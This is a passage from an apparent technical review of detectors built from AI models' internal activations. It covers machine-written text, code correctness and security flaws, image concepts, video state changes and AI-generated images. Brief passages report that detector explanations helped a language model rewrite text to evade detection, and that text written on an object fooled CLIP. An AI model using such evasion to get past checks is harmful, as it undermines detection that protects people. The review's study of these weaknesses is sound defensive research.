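The double colons are a formatting habit that a different prompt could easily remove. The word "seems" is closer to style, since reviewers use it to soften criticism. The researchers argue that a formatting habit can be legitimate evidence if a model keeps it across contexts, and they let the auditor decide which latents to allow. Using such habits seems reasonable for filtering a large collection, but double colons would be a poor basis for accusing a reviewer of misconduct.

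The auditor also found problems in the detectors for general text. Some of the most influential latents from the public dictionaries responded to HTML attributes and software licences, which have more to do with a text's subject and source than its style. After further training of the dictionaries, the top latent responded to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model".

An explanation is useful only if the property it names causes the decision. To test this, the researchers had Gemini rewrite texts to remove one described property at a time. On the reviews, the effect of a rewrite correlated well with the latent's calculated importance (0.69 to 0.81). On general text the correlation was weaker (0.36 to 0.62), partly because some properties, such as full stops, are hard to remove by rewriting. In an informal check of some descriptions, about half were nearly perfect and the rest were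 too broad to varying degrees.

### Directions compared with simple text patterns

*SV-Detect* (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva, 2026) uses directions instead of latents. It runs a text through GPT-Neo 2.7B, an older open model, and averages the activations in each layer. For each layer, a logistic regression trained on human-written and machine-written examples gives a direction. The detector measures how closely the text's average activation aligns with each direction, and a second logistic regression combines these scores.

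On DetectRL, a benchmark with several genres and generators, SV-Detect's AUROC was at least 0.998 when the training and test texts came from the same source. RoBERTa, a small fine-tuned text classifier, did about as well and took 7 milliseconds per text, compared with 26 for SV-Detect. SV-Detect did better on unfamiliar sources. For example, its F1 score was roughly 7 to 14 points higher than RoBERTa's when the genre changed.

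To find out how much simple writing habits explain, the researchers also trained a classifier on patterns that a short program can count. These include em-dashes, curly quotation marks, bold text, connectives such as "Moreover", casual words such as "kinda", and text length. The other benchmark in the table, MIRAGE, covers text that a model generated, polished or rewrote.

| Benchmark | Simple patterns, AUROC | SV-Detect, AUROC |
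|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| DetectRL | 0.88 to 0.91 | above 0.99 |

On generated text in MIRAGE, the patterns scored about 0.77 and SV-Detect 0.99. SV-Detect's MIRAGE figures come from a version with extra training data and separate directions for generated, polished and rewritten text. The standard version scored 0.98 on generated text but 0.91 on polished and rewritten text, so its lead over the patterns was smaller there.

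Surface habits therefore explain much of the detection performance, especially on DetectRL. The 77% figure for MIRAGE isn't the share of the signal that is superficial, because guessing already scores 0.5. The patterns also give only a lower limit on what surface habits can explain. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva interpret the gap as information in the model's activations that their patterns miss, but some of it could come from other surface habits, such as the frequencies of words they didn't count. On the peer reviews, gram2vec's longer list of countable features was enough for near-perfect detection.

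A more direct test would match human and machine-written texts on these patterns and check whether the directions still separate them.

### Machine-written or just formal?

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva also passed directions from four models through the models' output layers to see which words each direction promotes. On the machine side, all four promoted "endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing". The human side was less consistent but included "anyway", "basically" and "really". This looks a lot like the difference between formal and casual English.

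*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measures formality using features such as word length and the share of words with Latin roots. Models' answers were most formal in a school setting and least formal in a vlog, and were still fairly formal in a neutral setting. A detector trained on models' default output could therefore learn to treat formality as evidence of machine writing. It would then be more likely to flag people who write formally and to miss text from models asked to write casually.

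However, English vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3 8B and tested them on social-media posts in languages not in the training data. The average AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.93 across test languages. A probe trained on Russian posts can't recognise Chinese ones by English words such as "utilizing", although it might still respond to formality or formatting.

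These probes needed only 10 to 100 training examples to nearly reach their best performance, and on familiar data they matched or beat all 16 earlier detectors in the study. One design, which combined all the layers in a single probe, transferred less well to news articles. The researchers think it had overfitted to signs of formal writing. They say their results don't establish a universal direction for machine-written text.

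### Grammar, genre and individual authors

Probes can detect some other properties of prose very accurately. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports on probes trained on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other contains a small error. Because the sentences in each pair are nearly identical, a probe can't learn to tell them apart by topic or length. On separate synthetic sentences, the probes had an AUROC of 0.97 or 0.98 in all six models tested. Synthetic errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes people make.

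Formality and genre are harder to test separately, because a change of genre usually also changes the subject and layout. Agarwal's probes for academic tone, for example, could have succeeded by distinguishing research abstracts from Reddit posts. The language-identification study of Llama 3.2 1B found separate latents for conversational and formal English, but didn't measure how well they detect either style.

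To recognise individual authors, researchers usually train a model for that purpose instead of looking for an existing feature. As *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (2025) describes, training gives similar vectors to documents by the same author on different topics, so that the distance between vectors reflects authorship more than subject. These style vectors can also distinguish the writing of different language models.

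It is less clear what the vectors contain. *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) describes a method that groups similar authors and has language models describe their writing. The method produced 1,470 style features, ranging from "passive voice" to "mathematical equations". The second mostly reflects subject matter, so it would be little help in recognising a physicist's private letters about other topics.

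*Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) compares six embeddings used for authorship and finds that their variance is distributed very similarly across their main directions. The paper takes this as a sign that the embeddings capture overlapping stylistic information. This is weak evidence, because two embeddings can have the same distribution of variance even when their main directions represent different features.

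### New prompts and false accusations

Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that machine-written text is easy to detect when the model is given a default prompt, but difficult when the style of the prompt changes. They found student essays and Yelp reviews the most difficult domains, probably because the models were imitating a personal style.

The genre of the training text also affects detection. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva tested SV-Detect on creative writing. With GPT-Neo, its AUROC was 0.994 after training on reviews but 0.830 after training on news. With Qwen3 1.7B, the second figure rose to 0.963. The generators in the COLING and peer-review datasets are also from 2024 or earlier, so good results on them may not carry over to current models.

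False alarms are the main danger when a detector's result can lead to punishment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 student essays are machine-written, and a school uses the best detector in the COLING comparison, with 89% recall and 5% false positives. It would flag 89 machine-written essays and 45 of the 900 human-written ones, so about a third of the flagged students would be innocent. With the fine-tuned Gemma detector, which has 53% recall, almost half of the flagged students would be innocent.

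Even this assumes that the false-positive rate is still 5% on the school's own essays. To check, the school would need recent essays that it knows its students wrote themselves. The rate could also be much higher for some students than the average. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva warn that detectors may disadvantage people whose writing differs from the training data, and they describe SV-Detect as support for a decision, not proof of misconduct.

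An auditable detector's explanations give an accused student something to contest, but they also show people what to change to avoid detection. When Dugan and colleagues gave a language model the detector's explanations, its rewrites escaped detection far more often than rewrites made with general instructions to sound human.

Many texts don't fit a yes-or-no label, because a person may write a draft and have a model polish it. Quaremba and colleagues trained their probes only on human-written and machine-written examples, but the scores from one probe design still rose with the amount of AI editing. A score like this could help estimate how heavily a model edited a text, but a teacher couldn't use it to determine whether the ideas were the student's own.

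## Recognising programming languages, bugs and security flaws in code

Software can check many properties of code. A compiler rejects code that breaks a language's rules, and a test suite checks whether a function returns the right answers. Static analysers search code, without running it, for patterns that often lead to errors or security holes. Researchers can therefore label thousands of programs with little human judgement, including programs that a model has just written. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, calls code generation a particularly clean field for this reason.

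The same tools are also alternatives to detectors built from a model's activations. A neuron that finds an error most of the time is unnecessary if a compiler finds it with certainty. Internal detectors are more useful where these tools are weaker, mainly in judging whether a program does what it should and whether it is secure.

### Programming languages

In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) recorded how often each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B fires on 11 programming languages and on English. They selected about 400 neurons per language by activation-probability entropy, the measure used earlier for human languages. Neurons exclusive to one programming language tended to be in the top layers.

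The researchers then switched off each language's neurons and measured how much worse the model became at predicting every language. They could remove English neurons with little effect on code, but they struggled to find C# and Java neurons they could remove without harming other programming languages. C# and Java share much of their syntax with other languages, including keywords such as "if", "while" and "return", so a neuron that responds to a Java loop may respond to the same loop in C#. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) proposes a different score, designed for code, and checks the neurons it selects with the same kind of removal test.

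Removing neurons shows whether a model relies on them, but it doesn't measure how accurately they would identify the language of a file. They would also have trouble competing with existing tools. GitHub's Linguist, which labels the languages in code repositories, checks file names and extensions, and uses a small statistical classifier only if these leave several candidates. It can easily distinguish Java from C#, the hardest pair for neurons, because their files have different extensions. Neurons might help with a fragment pasted into a chat, but a small classifier trained on code would be the obvious thing to try first.

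### The code-error latent

The best-known feature for errors in code comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), an Anthropic study of dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature fired on a Python function that took the arguments "left" and "right" but returned "left + rihgt". The researchers ran further tests to rule out simpler explanations.

| Simpler explanation | Test | Latent |
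|---|---|---|
| It responds only to Python | The same mistake in C and Scheme | Fires |
| It responds to any typing mistake | "Turn rihgt" in English directions | Silent |
| It responds only to typing mistakes in code | Correctly spelled code that divides by zero | Fires |

The latent also fired on array overflows, on adding a string to a number and on writing to a null pointer. Forcing it to a high value on correct code made the model produce an error message. Forcing it to a strongly negative value on the misspelled function made the model predict the output of the correctly spelled version.

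These contrasts are good evidence that the latent responds to errors and not just to spelling, and the researchers suspected that many other latents represent other kinds of error. But they were studying what latents mean, and didn't measure how many bugs this one would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm. It also fires when a program exits with an error code, which means that something has gone wrong but not necessarily that the code has a bug. Most of the examples are mistakes that a compiler or interpreter would report anyway, and bugs that let code run normally but return the wrong answer are harder to detect.

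### Predicting whether code is correct

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for single latents that predict whether Gemma 2 2B will solve a short Python problem from the MBPP benchmark. They read the latents at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote any code. They describe the best latent for predicting failure as detecting errors reliably, with a recall of 0.985, a precision of 0.703 and an F1 of 0.821.

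The F1 is misleading because most of the programs were wrong. The published figures for this latent and for the best latent for correct code imply a failure rate between 59% and 71%, so flagging every program would give an F1 between 0.74 and 0.83. The latent's AUROC, which doesn't depend on the failure rate, was only about 0.6. The latent also responded to foreign-language tokens, and the latent for correct code responded to formatting, so names such as "wrong code" and "correct code" would not describe them accurately.

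In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) combined many latents from GPT-2 Small or a small Gemma model in a random forest, a classifier made of decision trees. They used three sets of Java functions, with a buggy and a corrected version of each function. The best F1 scores on the three sets were 0.89, 0.76 and 0.67, and classifiers using the latents generally beat both word-count classifiers and fine-tuned language models.

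The 0.89 comes from a dataset with only 90 bugs, which leaves about 36 functions for testing. A detector that flagged every function would also score 0.67, since half of them are buggy. The researchers split the data at random, so functions from the same project could appear in both training and testing. They also didn't compare the latents with a probe on raw activations, and they warn that the classifiers may have learned surface patterns.

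Researchers have tested probes more thoroughly. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, found a direction for correctness by comparing a model's activations on correct and incorrect programs for the same task. Ranking programs by this direction worked better than ranking them by the probability the model assigned to them or by its stated confidence. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested how well such directions work on other data, using four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The task was to pick the correct program out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

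| Data used to find the direction | Accuracy on HumanEval | Accuracy on BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| The same benchmark | 50% | 52% |
| MBPP+, another benchmark | 43% | 35% |
| Tasks written by a language model | 42% | 22% |

These figures are averages over many ways of finding and reading the direction. With the best settings for BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external libraries, accuracy reached 71% to 77%. Those settings average the activations over the whole program, but on HumanEval's simpler problems, using the last token's activations usually worked better. Finding the direction with the difference of means was the only choice that generally did better on both benchmarks.

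Correct and incorrect programs for a task often also differ in style, so the researchers tried to isolate the error. They made small edits to correct programs, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and kept the edits that made the tests fail. On BigCodeBench, a direction learned from these pairs was 83.3% accurate on new pairs of the same kind. Accuracy fell to 19.6% when the direction was used to choose among independently written programs, compared with 56.7% for directions learned from ordinary BigCodeBench programs. Part of this drop came from choosing the wrong layer, but the direction was much worse even at its best layer. On HumanEval the loss was only about 5 points. Detecting an error inserted into a correct program therefore seems to be a different skill from judging an independently written program.

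Di Cicco tried to predict whether a model's code would work before the model wrote any. A probe on Qwen3 4B, run at the end of the prompt for 444 programming tasks, had an AUROC of 0.881 for whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and removing its linear effect from the activations lowered the probe's score only to 0.842. However, the tasks ranged from easy to hard and Di Cicco didn't control for difficulty, so the probe may mostly detect hard problems. It also can't help choose between two solutions to the same task, because both share a prompt and get the same score.

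### Security flaws

Ground truth is less reliable for security than for correctness, because a function can pass all its tests and still be open to attack. Most datasets label a function as vulnerable before a security fix and safe afterwards. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, cite earlier reviews that found 20% to 71% of such labels were inaccurate and duplication was widespread. Many functions are also vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, which can't be determined from the function's code alone.

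Testing a detector on both the vulnerable and fixed versions of each function is stricter. A detector that flags both versions every time has an F1 of 0.67 without distinguishing any vulnerable function from its fix. When Cichoń and Dmitruk compared seven models on six benchmarks, F1 correlated closely with how often a model flagged both versions and hardly at all with how often it got both right.

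*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) trained probes on four types of flaw in Python and tested them on other types. *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) trained a probe with attention pooling on C and C++ functions and added information about the surrounding code to the prompt. Guessing would score 50% in every row of the table.

| Study | What counts as a success | Probe | Comparison |
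|---|---|---|---|
| Wiryadi | The vulnerable version scores higher, 147 real Python flaws | 61% to 67% across five models | 45% to 58% for the same models' best yes-or-no probabilities |
| Cichoń and Dmitruk | The vulnerable version scores higher, 564 C and C++ pairs of similar length | 78%, median of 67 models | 64% for a classifier based on word counts |
| Lbath and Amini | The function gets the right label, 870 C and C++ functions | 60% with the best single model | 51% for each of three static analysers |

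The probes recover information that is missing from the models' answers. In Wiryadi's tests, the models gave the same written verdict for both versions in 72% to 97% of cases. However, when the models reasoned before answering, the probe's lead over the yes-or-no probabilities was statistically significant for only one of the five models.

Lbath and Amini also compared their probe with VulTriage, which calls a language model several times to analyse each function. With the same model, VulTriage reached 59.2% accuracy and took about six minutes per function, while the probe took about one second. However, 60% is still a low accuracy, and the probe wrongly flagged 40% of the safe functions.

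Hardly any of this work uses named features. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) traces the features of Gemma 2 2B on 472 functions to study how the model processes vulnerable code. *SAGE* (Shan, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from SAEs, but it trains them together with a classifier on vulnerability labels. The result is closer to a probe than to a dictionary in which a user could look up "buffer overflow". So far, the evidence that security flaws can be detected from activations comes from probes.

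### Duplicates, new projects and renamed variables

A detector can score well because its test code resembles its training code, since developers copy functions and each project has its own habits. Cichoń and Dmitruk removed exact duplicates and kept each project entirely in either the training or the test set, so neither exact copies nor project habits explain their 78%. Near-duplicates in different projects could still have helped. Lbath and Amini found that keeping projects separate lowered accuracy by only 1.3 to 2.7 points. Their probe scored about 6 points lower on the final test set than in cross-validation, probably because the test set contains newer code.

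Length is a bigger problem. Security fixes usually add code, such as a check on the size of an input, and the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs. On the full set, always calling the shorter version vulnerable beat every probe, so the table uses pairs of similar length. On 125 pairs where the fix removed code, the probes' median score was 55%, close to chance. The probes seem to depend on the kind of code that fixes add, so they could miss flaws that are fixed by deleting code.

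Researchers have studied variable renaming less. Wiryadi cites a study in which trivial edits, such as renaming a variable or adding an unrelated library call, changed the verdicts of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 in 17% to 26% of cases. The closest evidence for probes concerns code correctness. Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite faulty programs, with changes such as new variable names, and kept the rewrites that failed in the same way as the originals. Adding these to the training pairs changed accuracy by less than 2 points. This suggests that the probe's direction didn't depend much on names, but it doesn't show that a vulnerability probe would give a function the same score after renaming. That would be easy to test, since variables can be renamed automatically without changing what the code does.

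### Where an internal detector could still help

Activations are most useful when nobody can run the code or check the result. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, tests are often incomplete or missing, or the model that wrote the code also wrote the tests. Running tests also takes a lot of compute when a model produces many candidate programs. A user could use a correctness direction to choose which candidates to test or review first. But to find a direction that works, the user needs programs that are similar to the new ones and already labelled correct or incorrect, so the method reduces the need for tests but doesn't remove it.

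Probes could also be useful before a program is finished. A system could use a probe like Di Cicco's to identify tasks that a small model will probably fail and give them to a larger model, even if the probe only detects difficulty. *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (2025) suggests judging code while the model is still writing it, so that a system could intervene early.

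All these methods need access to activations, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide. Wiryadi's solution is to have an open model read the code that a closed one has written. This works for finding flaws in finished code, but the open model's activations wouldn't show whether the closed model is about to fail.

Lbath and Amini want to screen every function for security flaws as a coding agent writes it, and pass the suspicious ones to a slower system that tries to prove the flaw is real. Their probe costs about $1 per 1,000 functions, compared with $9 to $61 for VulTriage. If 10 of 1,000 functions were vulnerable, the probe would flag 6 of them and 396 safe functions at the accuracy above. Picking 402 functions at random would find about 4. A higher threshold might give a better ratio, and Lbath and Amini plan to set one for each project and function. They will count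 the screen as a success if it finds more flaws than the slower system does alone, for the same number of functions passed on.

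## Detecting content in images and video

In images, researchers can also use an object's location to check whether a feature is named correctly. If a neuron responds to lamps, its activation should be high where the lamp is and low on the table beneath it. Once people have outlined the lamps in a set of photographs, a program can compare the activations of every neuron in a model with those outlines.

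### Matching neurons to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) made this comparison for convolutional networks, the standard image models of the time. Each neuron in such a network has an activation at every point of a coarse grid laid over the image. The researchers combined several datasets in which people had labelled colours, textures, materials, objects, object parts and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel.

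For each neuron, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. They enlarged the grid to the size of the image and marked the region M above the threshold. They then compared M with the labelled region L for each concept, using the intersection over union:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one, each summed over all the images. Suppose a neuron marks 5,000 pixels in a dataset, lamps cover 8,000, and 3,000 pixels are in both regions. The union is 5,000 + 8,000 − 3,000 = 10,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.30. As a detector of lamp pixels, the neuron has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.38.

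Bau and colleagues named each neuron after the concept with the highest IoU, and called it a detector if that IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is low. If lamps covered 5,000 pixels and a neuron marked 5,000 pixels, it could pass with only 385 of them on lamps, a precision below 8%. IoU also underrates neurons that detect common things. If sky covered 10% of all pixels, a neuron that marked only sky would have an IoU of only 0.05, because it marks so few pixels. IoU is therefore better for choosing a neuron's name from a list than for predicting how well the neuron would work as a detector.

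For each neuron, raters looked at 15 images that highlighted where it responded most strongly and judged whether its automatic name described most of them. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the deepest layer tested, compared with 91% of names that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names, partly because the dataset had few words for simple patterns.

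The researchers also replaced the 256 neurons in that last layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The mixtures contained the same information but matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. This is good evidence that neurons are more meaningful than random directions, but not that they are better than directions someone has searched for, such as a trained probe.

### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

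Some neurons in newer models respond to a subject however it appears. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes a CLIP neuron for Spider-Man that responds to photographs of someone in the costume, to comics and drawings, and to the written word "spider". OpenAI compared CLIP with the older InceptionV1, which has a neuron that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them.

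This range is useful for searching a large image collection. A user could use one neuron to find photographs, sketches and posters of a character, without collecting labelled examples of each. But the Spider-Man neuron also responds to real spiders, and because it responds to text, it could flag a page from a biology book.

People can also exploit the response to text. OpenAI found that text in an image can often control the activations of CLIP's neurons, and that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when someone wrote "iPod" on the apple. Anyone who builds a detector from such a neuron should test it on images that contain the word without the object. Covering the text and rerunning the detector would show how much the text contributed to the score.

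### Dictionaries for image models

In most current image models, the tokens are square patches of the image. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. Many models add one more token whose activation summarises the whole image.

An SAE for an image model works the same way as one for text. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training one on the activations of randomly chosen patches. Each latent then has a value for every patch, and arranging these values on the patch grid gives a heat map of where the latent fires. Max pooling over the patches gives a score for the whole image. The heat map is only a rough guide to location, because attention moves information between patches. An SAE trained only on the summary token gives no heat map.

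To name latents from images, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, split each image into a 4 × 4 grid and had an image-text model caption every square. A language model then described each latent using the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated it. The researchers tested the description by simulation, as for text, on ten other images, five of them chosen at random.

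Across 27 combinations of SAE, image model and dataset, the average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. All the SAEs reconstructed the activations well, explaining at least 89% of the variance, so good reconstruction didn't guarantee latents that were easy to describe. In a small survey on two latents, one for branches and one for water, the language model's predictions were more accurate than those of the 16 participants on average.

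The captions may partly explain the low correlations. The prompt covered only textures, shapes and colours, and most of the descriptions were generic. A latent for owls could score poorly because no caption mentioned an owl.

Other scores avoid captions by checking whether the images that activate a latent resemble each other. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) shows that the result depends heavily on how resemblance is measured. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings of two images was 0.52 in CLIP and 0.07 in DINOv3, so a score based on CLIP rates even unrelated images as similar. The paper also describes a DINOv3 latent whose top images mixed animals, textures, boats and food. A high score might hide a mixture that is obvious from looking at the images.

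### Testing latents by editing the picture

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used human labels instead. One of their datasets contains bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as wing colour or belly pattern. For each attribute, they looked for the latent whose firing best matched the labels. They also tried groups of up to three latents, counting the attribute as present if any of them fired.

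Groups of latents matched the labels better than single latents did, but with CLIP they still scored well below a linear probe trained on the raw embeddings, for every type of SAE and dictionary size. Some attributes may also need a different rule for combining latents. For example, flagging every bird that activates either a stripe latent or a belly latent is a poor way to find striped bellies.

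A latent can match the labels for the wrong reason. For example, it might match the label for striped bellies by detecting reeds, because birds with striped bellies tend to sit on them. To check for this, the researchers used an image generator to change one attribute, such as making a plain breast spotted, while keeping the rest of the bird and the background the same. A latent for spotted breasts should start firing after the edit.

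For TopK SAEs on the bird images, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. A larger dictionary has more latents, so there are more chances that one happens to fit the labels. Klotz and colleagues recommend using moderately sized dictionaries and running both kinds of test. Someone who has already chosen a detector could also use the edit test, since it needs only pairs of images rather than a large labelled set.

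Medical researchers can avoid searching for a latent by training a model on the concepts they need. *From black-box prediction to transparent insight*, a review of liver cancer research, describes models that first predict signs radiologists already use, such as how a lesion looks on a scan after an injection of contrast dye, and then base the diagnosis on them. These signs have agreed definitions, but training requires labels for each one.

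### Latents and raw features on unfamiliar images

A user who has labels for whole images can train a classifier on either raw features or latents. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared the two on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 object classes. They trained linear classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on four other sets with the same classes. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last row is the average for the four other sets.

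| Test images | DINOv2, raw | DINOv2, latents | CLIP, raw | CLIP, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| Difficult photographs | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| Art and cartoons | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 |
| Average, unfamiliar sets | 67.6 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 55.4 |

The averages don't support Olson and colleagues' conclusion that latents improve performance on unfamiliar images. Latents helped on new photographs and slightly on sketches, but with DINOv2 they lost almost nine points on art and cartoons. With ResNet, an older network trained only on ImageNet, they did worse on all five sets. The SAEs were also trained only on ImageNet photographs, so their dictionaries may have lacked latents for painted or cartoon versions of objects.

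Some of the loss comes from silent latents, as in the earlier French contract example. Olson and colleagues found that skipping the SAE's activation step, which sets low scores to zero, improved classification for the sparsest SAEs.

Their latents do seem useful for detecting broad categories. In one late layer of DINOv2, 90 latents each responded to every ImageNet class in a larger group, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships, and to no other classes. A user could search for whales with one such latent instead of combining separate detectors for each species. However, these results are for whole classes and don't measure precision or recall on individual images.

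### State changes in video

Video also contains events, such as a hand opening a jar, that may not be clear from a single frame. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) tests whether latents help detect such events. The study uses V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta that learns by predicting its own representation of hidden parts of a clip.

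Tjitrahardja used 5,000 eight-second clips from Ego4D, a collection of video from wearable cameras. In half of the clips, an object changes state, for example in shape or composition. Tjitrahardja trained on 3,000 clips from 90 videos and tested on 2,000 clips from 60 other videos, so a classifier couldn't succeed by recognising a kitchen from the training set.

V-JEPA 2 divides each clip into 32 time steps of 256 patches each. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represented each patch's activation using at most 32 of its 16,384 latents. Tjitrahardja then trained linear classifiers on the raw activations and on the SAE latents, with several kinds of pooling.

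| Input | Pooling | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Mean over the whole clip | 0.623 | 57.5% |
| Raw activations | Maximum over the whole clip | 0.600 | 57.5% |
| Raw activations | 8 time steps | 0.665 | 61.3% |
| Raw activations | 32 time steps | 0.702 | 65.4% |
| Latents | 8 time steps | 0.709 | 65.0% |
| Latents | 32 time steps | 0.751 | 68.2% |

Keeping the time steps separate helped both kinds of input, as expected for an event that unfolds over time. Latents also worked better than raw activations, which is unusual among the comparisons so far. But the result comes from a single split of the videos, and Tjitrahardja trained the two classifiers with different software and settings. The classifier on latents also had 16 times as many inputs. A probe with attention pooling on the raw activations would be a stronger baseline.

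The study found no single latent that detects state changes. Tjitrahardja examined the ten latents whose activation rose most around the moment of change, using five clips for each. Five of the latents had a recurring pattern, most clearly a hand repositioning an object, and the other five were ambiguous. The time of a latent's peak also correlated only weakly with when the change began (at most 0.15, positive or negative).

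### Images made by AI

The most successful reuse of frozen image models is in detecting generated images, and it needs no named features. Earlier detectors were networks trained end to end on real and generated images. In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) found that these failed on new generators because they learned to look for traces of the generator used in training and classified everything else as real. They tested a detector trained on images from ProGAN, an older type of generator than today's diffusion models. In a test on one diffusion model, it recognised 99.6% of the real images but only 3% of the generated ones.

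Generated images can be detected with features that were not trained for this task. One method runs each image through an unchanged CLIP model, which gives 768 numbers, and compares these with the numbers for labelled real and ProGAN images. It then gives the image the label of its nearest neighbour. On unseen types of generator, this method was 25.9 percentage points more accurate than an earlier detector. A linear classifier on the same numbers was 23.4 points more accurate than the earlier detector, and needed less memory and computation than the nearest-neighbour method.

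The method works much better with newer image models. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on several frozen models, using generated images only from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives average accuracy on three kinds of test, where guessing would score 50%. The recent generators include GPT-4o and Google's Nano Banana. DDA and OMAT are specialised detectors.

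| Detector | Eight older generators | Images from the web | Nine recent generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, as in Ojha and colleagues | 81.7% | 61.7% | 53.1% |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 89.2% | 84.2% | 90.7% |
| Perception Encoder | 93.8% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| DINOv3 | 96.4% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
| DDA | 89.0% | 85.0% | 69.5% |
| OMAT | 94.6% | 63.6% | 61.5% |

Detection with the original CLIP is now close to chance on recent generators, so the choice of frozen model matters more than the method. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) got an average AUROC of 0.988 over ten generators with the largest DINOv3 (7 billion parameters), with a low of 0.922 on Adobe's Firefly. Smaller versions of DINOv3 averaged 0.88 to 0.94. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) also found a large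 gap between models on five generators, with 0.988 for DINOv3 and 0.881 for CLIP.

If the frozen model can also embed text, text descriptions can improve the classifier. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) initializes the classifier's weights with the model's embeddings of texts that describe real and AI-generated images, instead of with random values. With Perception Encoder, this raised average accuracy on web images from 84.8% to 92.9%.

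The evidence is mixed on whether a user should also fine-tune the image model. Zhou and colleagues found that light fine-tuning lowered DINOv3's accuracy on one set of web images from 91.4% to between 72% and 80%. Cozzolino and colleagues found that it raised the average AUROC on their ten generators from 0.988 to 0.995. Fine-tuning may improve detection on clean images but make the detector rely more on details that images lose on the web.

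### What the frozen models respond to

Zhou and colleagues think these models learned to recognise generated images because their web training data contained many of them. They compared the standard DINOv3 with a version that Meta trained only on satellite images. On the same set of web images, the standard version detected 89.5% of the generated ones and the satellite version 12.1%. However, the satellite version wasn't trained on ordinary photographs either, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training on generated images.

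Models trained on captions provide better evidence. Zhou and colleagues checked which words from a list best matched generated images, without using a classifier. On three collections from the web, the best match was "AI generated" for MetaCLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, while for the original CLIP it was mostly a word for the content or style, such as "portrait".

Cozzolino and colleagues tested whether the detectors rely on visible mistakes, such as a hand with six fingers. They added noise to real photographs and had a diffusion model rebuild them. Unless they added a great deal of noise, the copies showed the same content as the originals, but the detector's score still moved towards "generated". They then swapped parts of the signal between originals and copies, and found that most of the evidence was in coarse and medium-scale variations, not in the finest detail.

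This also helps explain how a detector can work on a generator it has never seen. Different generators seem to leave some of the same traces. One of the ten generators, PixelDiT, came out in November 2025 and has a very different design from Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet the largest DINOv3 model separated PixelDiT's images from real ones almost perfectly.

### Compression, resizing and edited images

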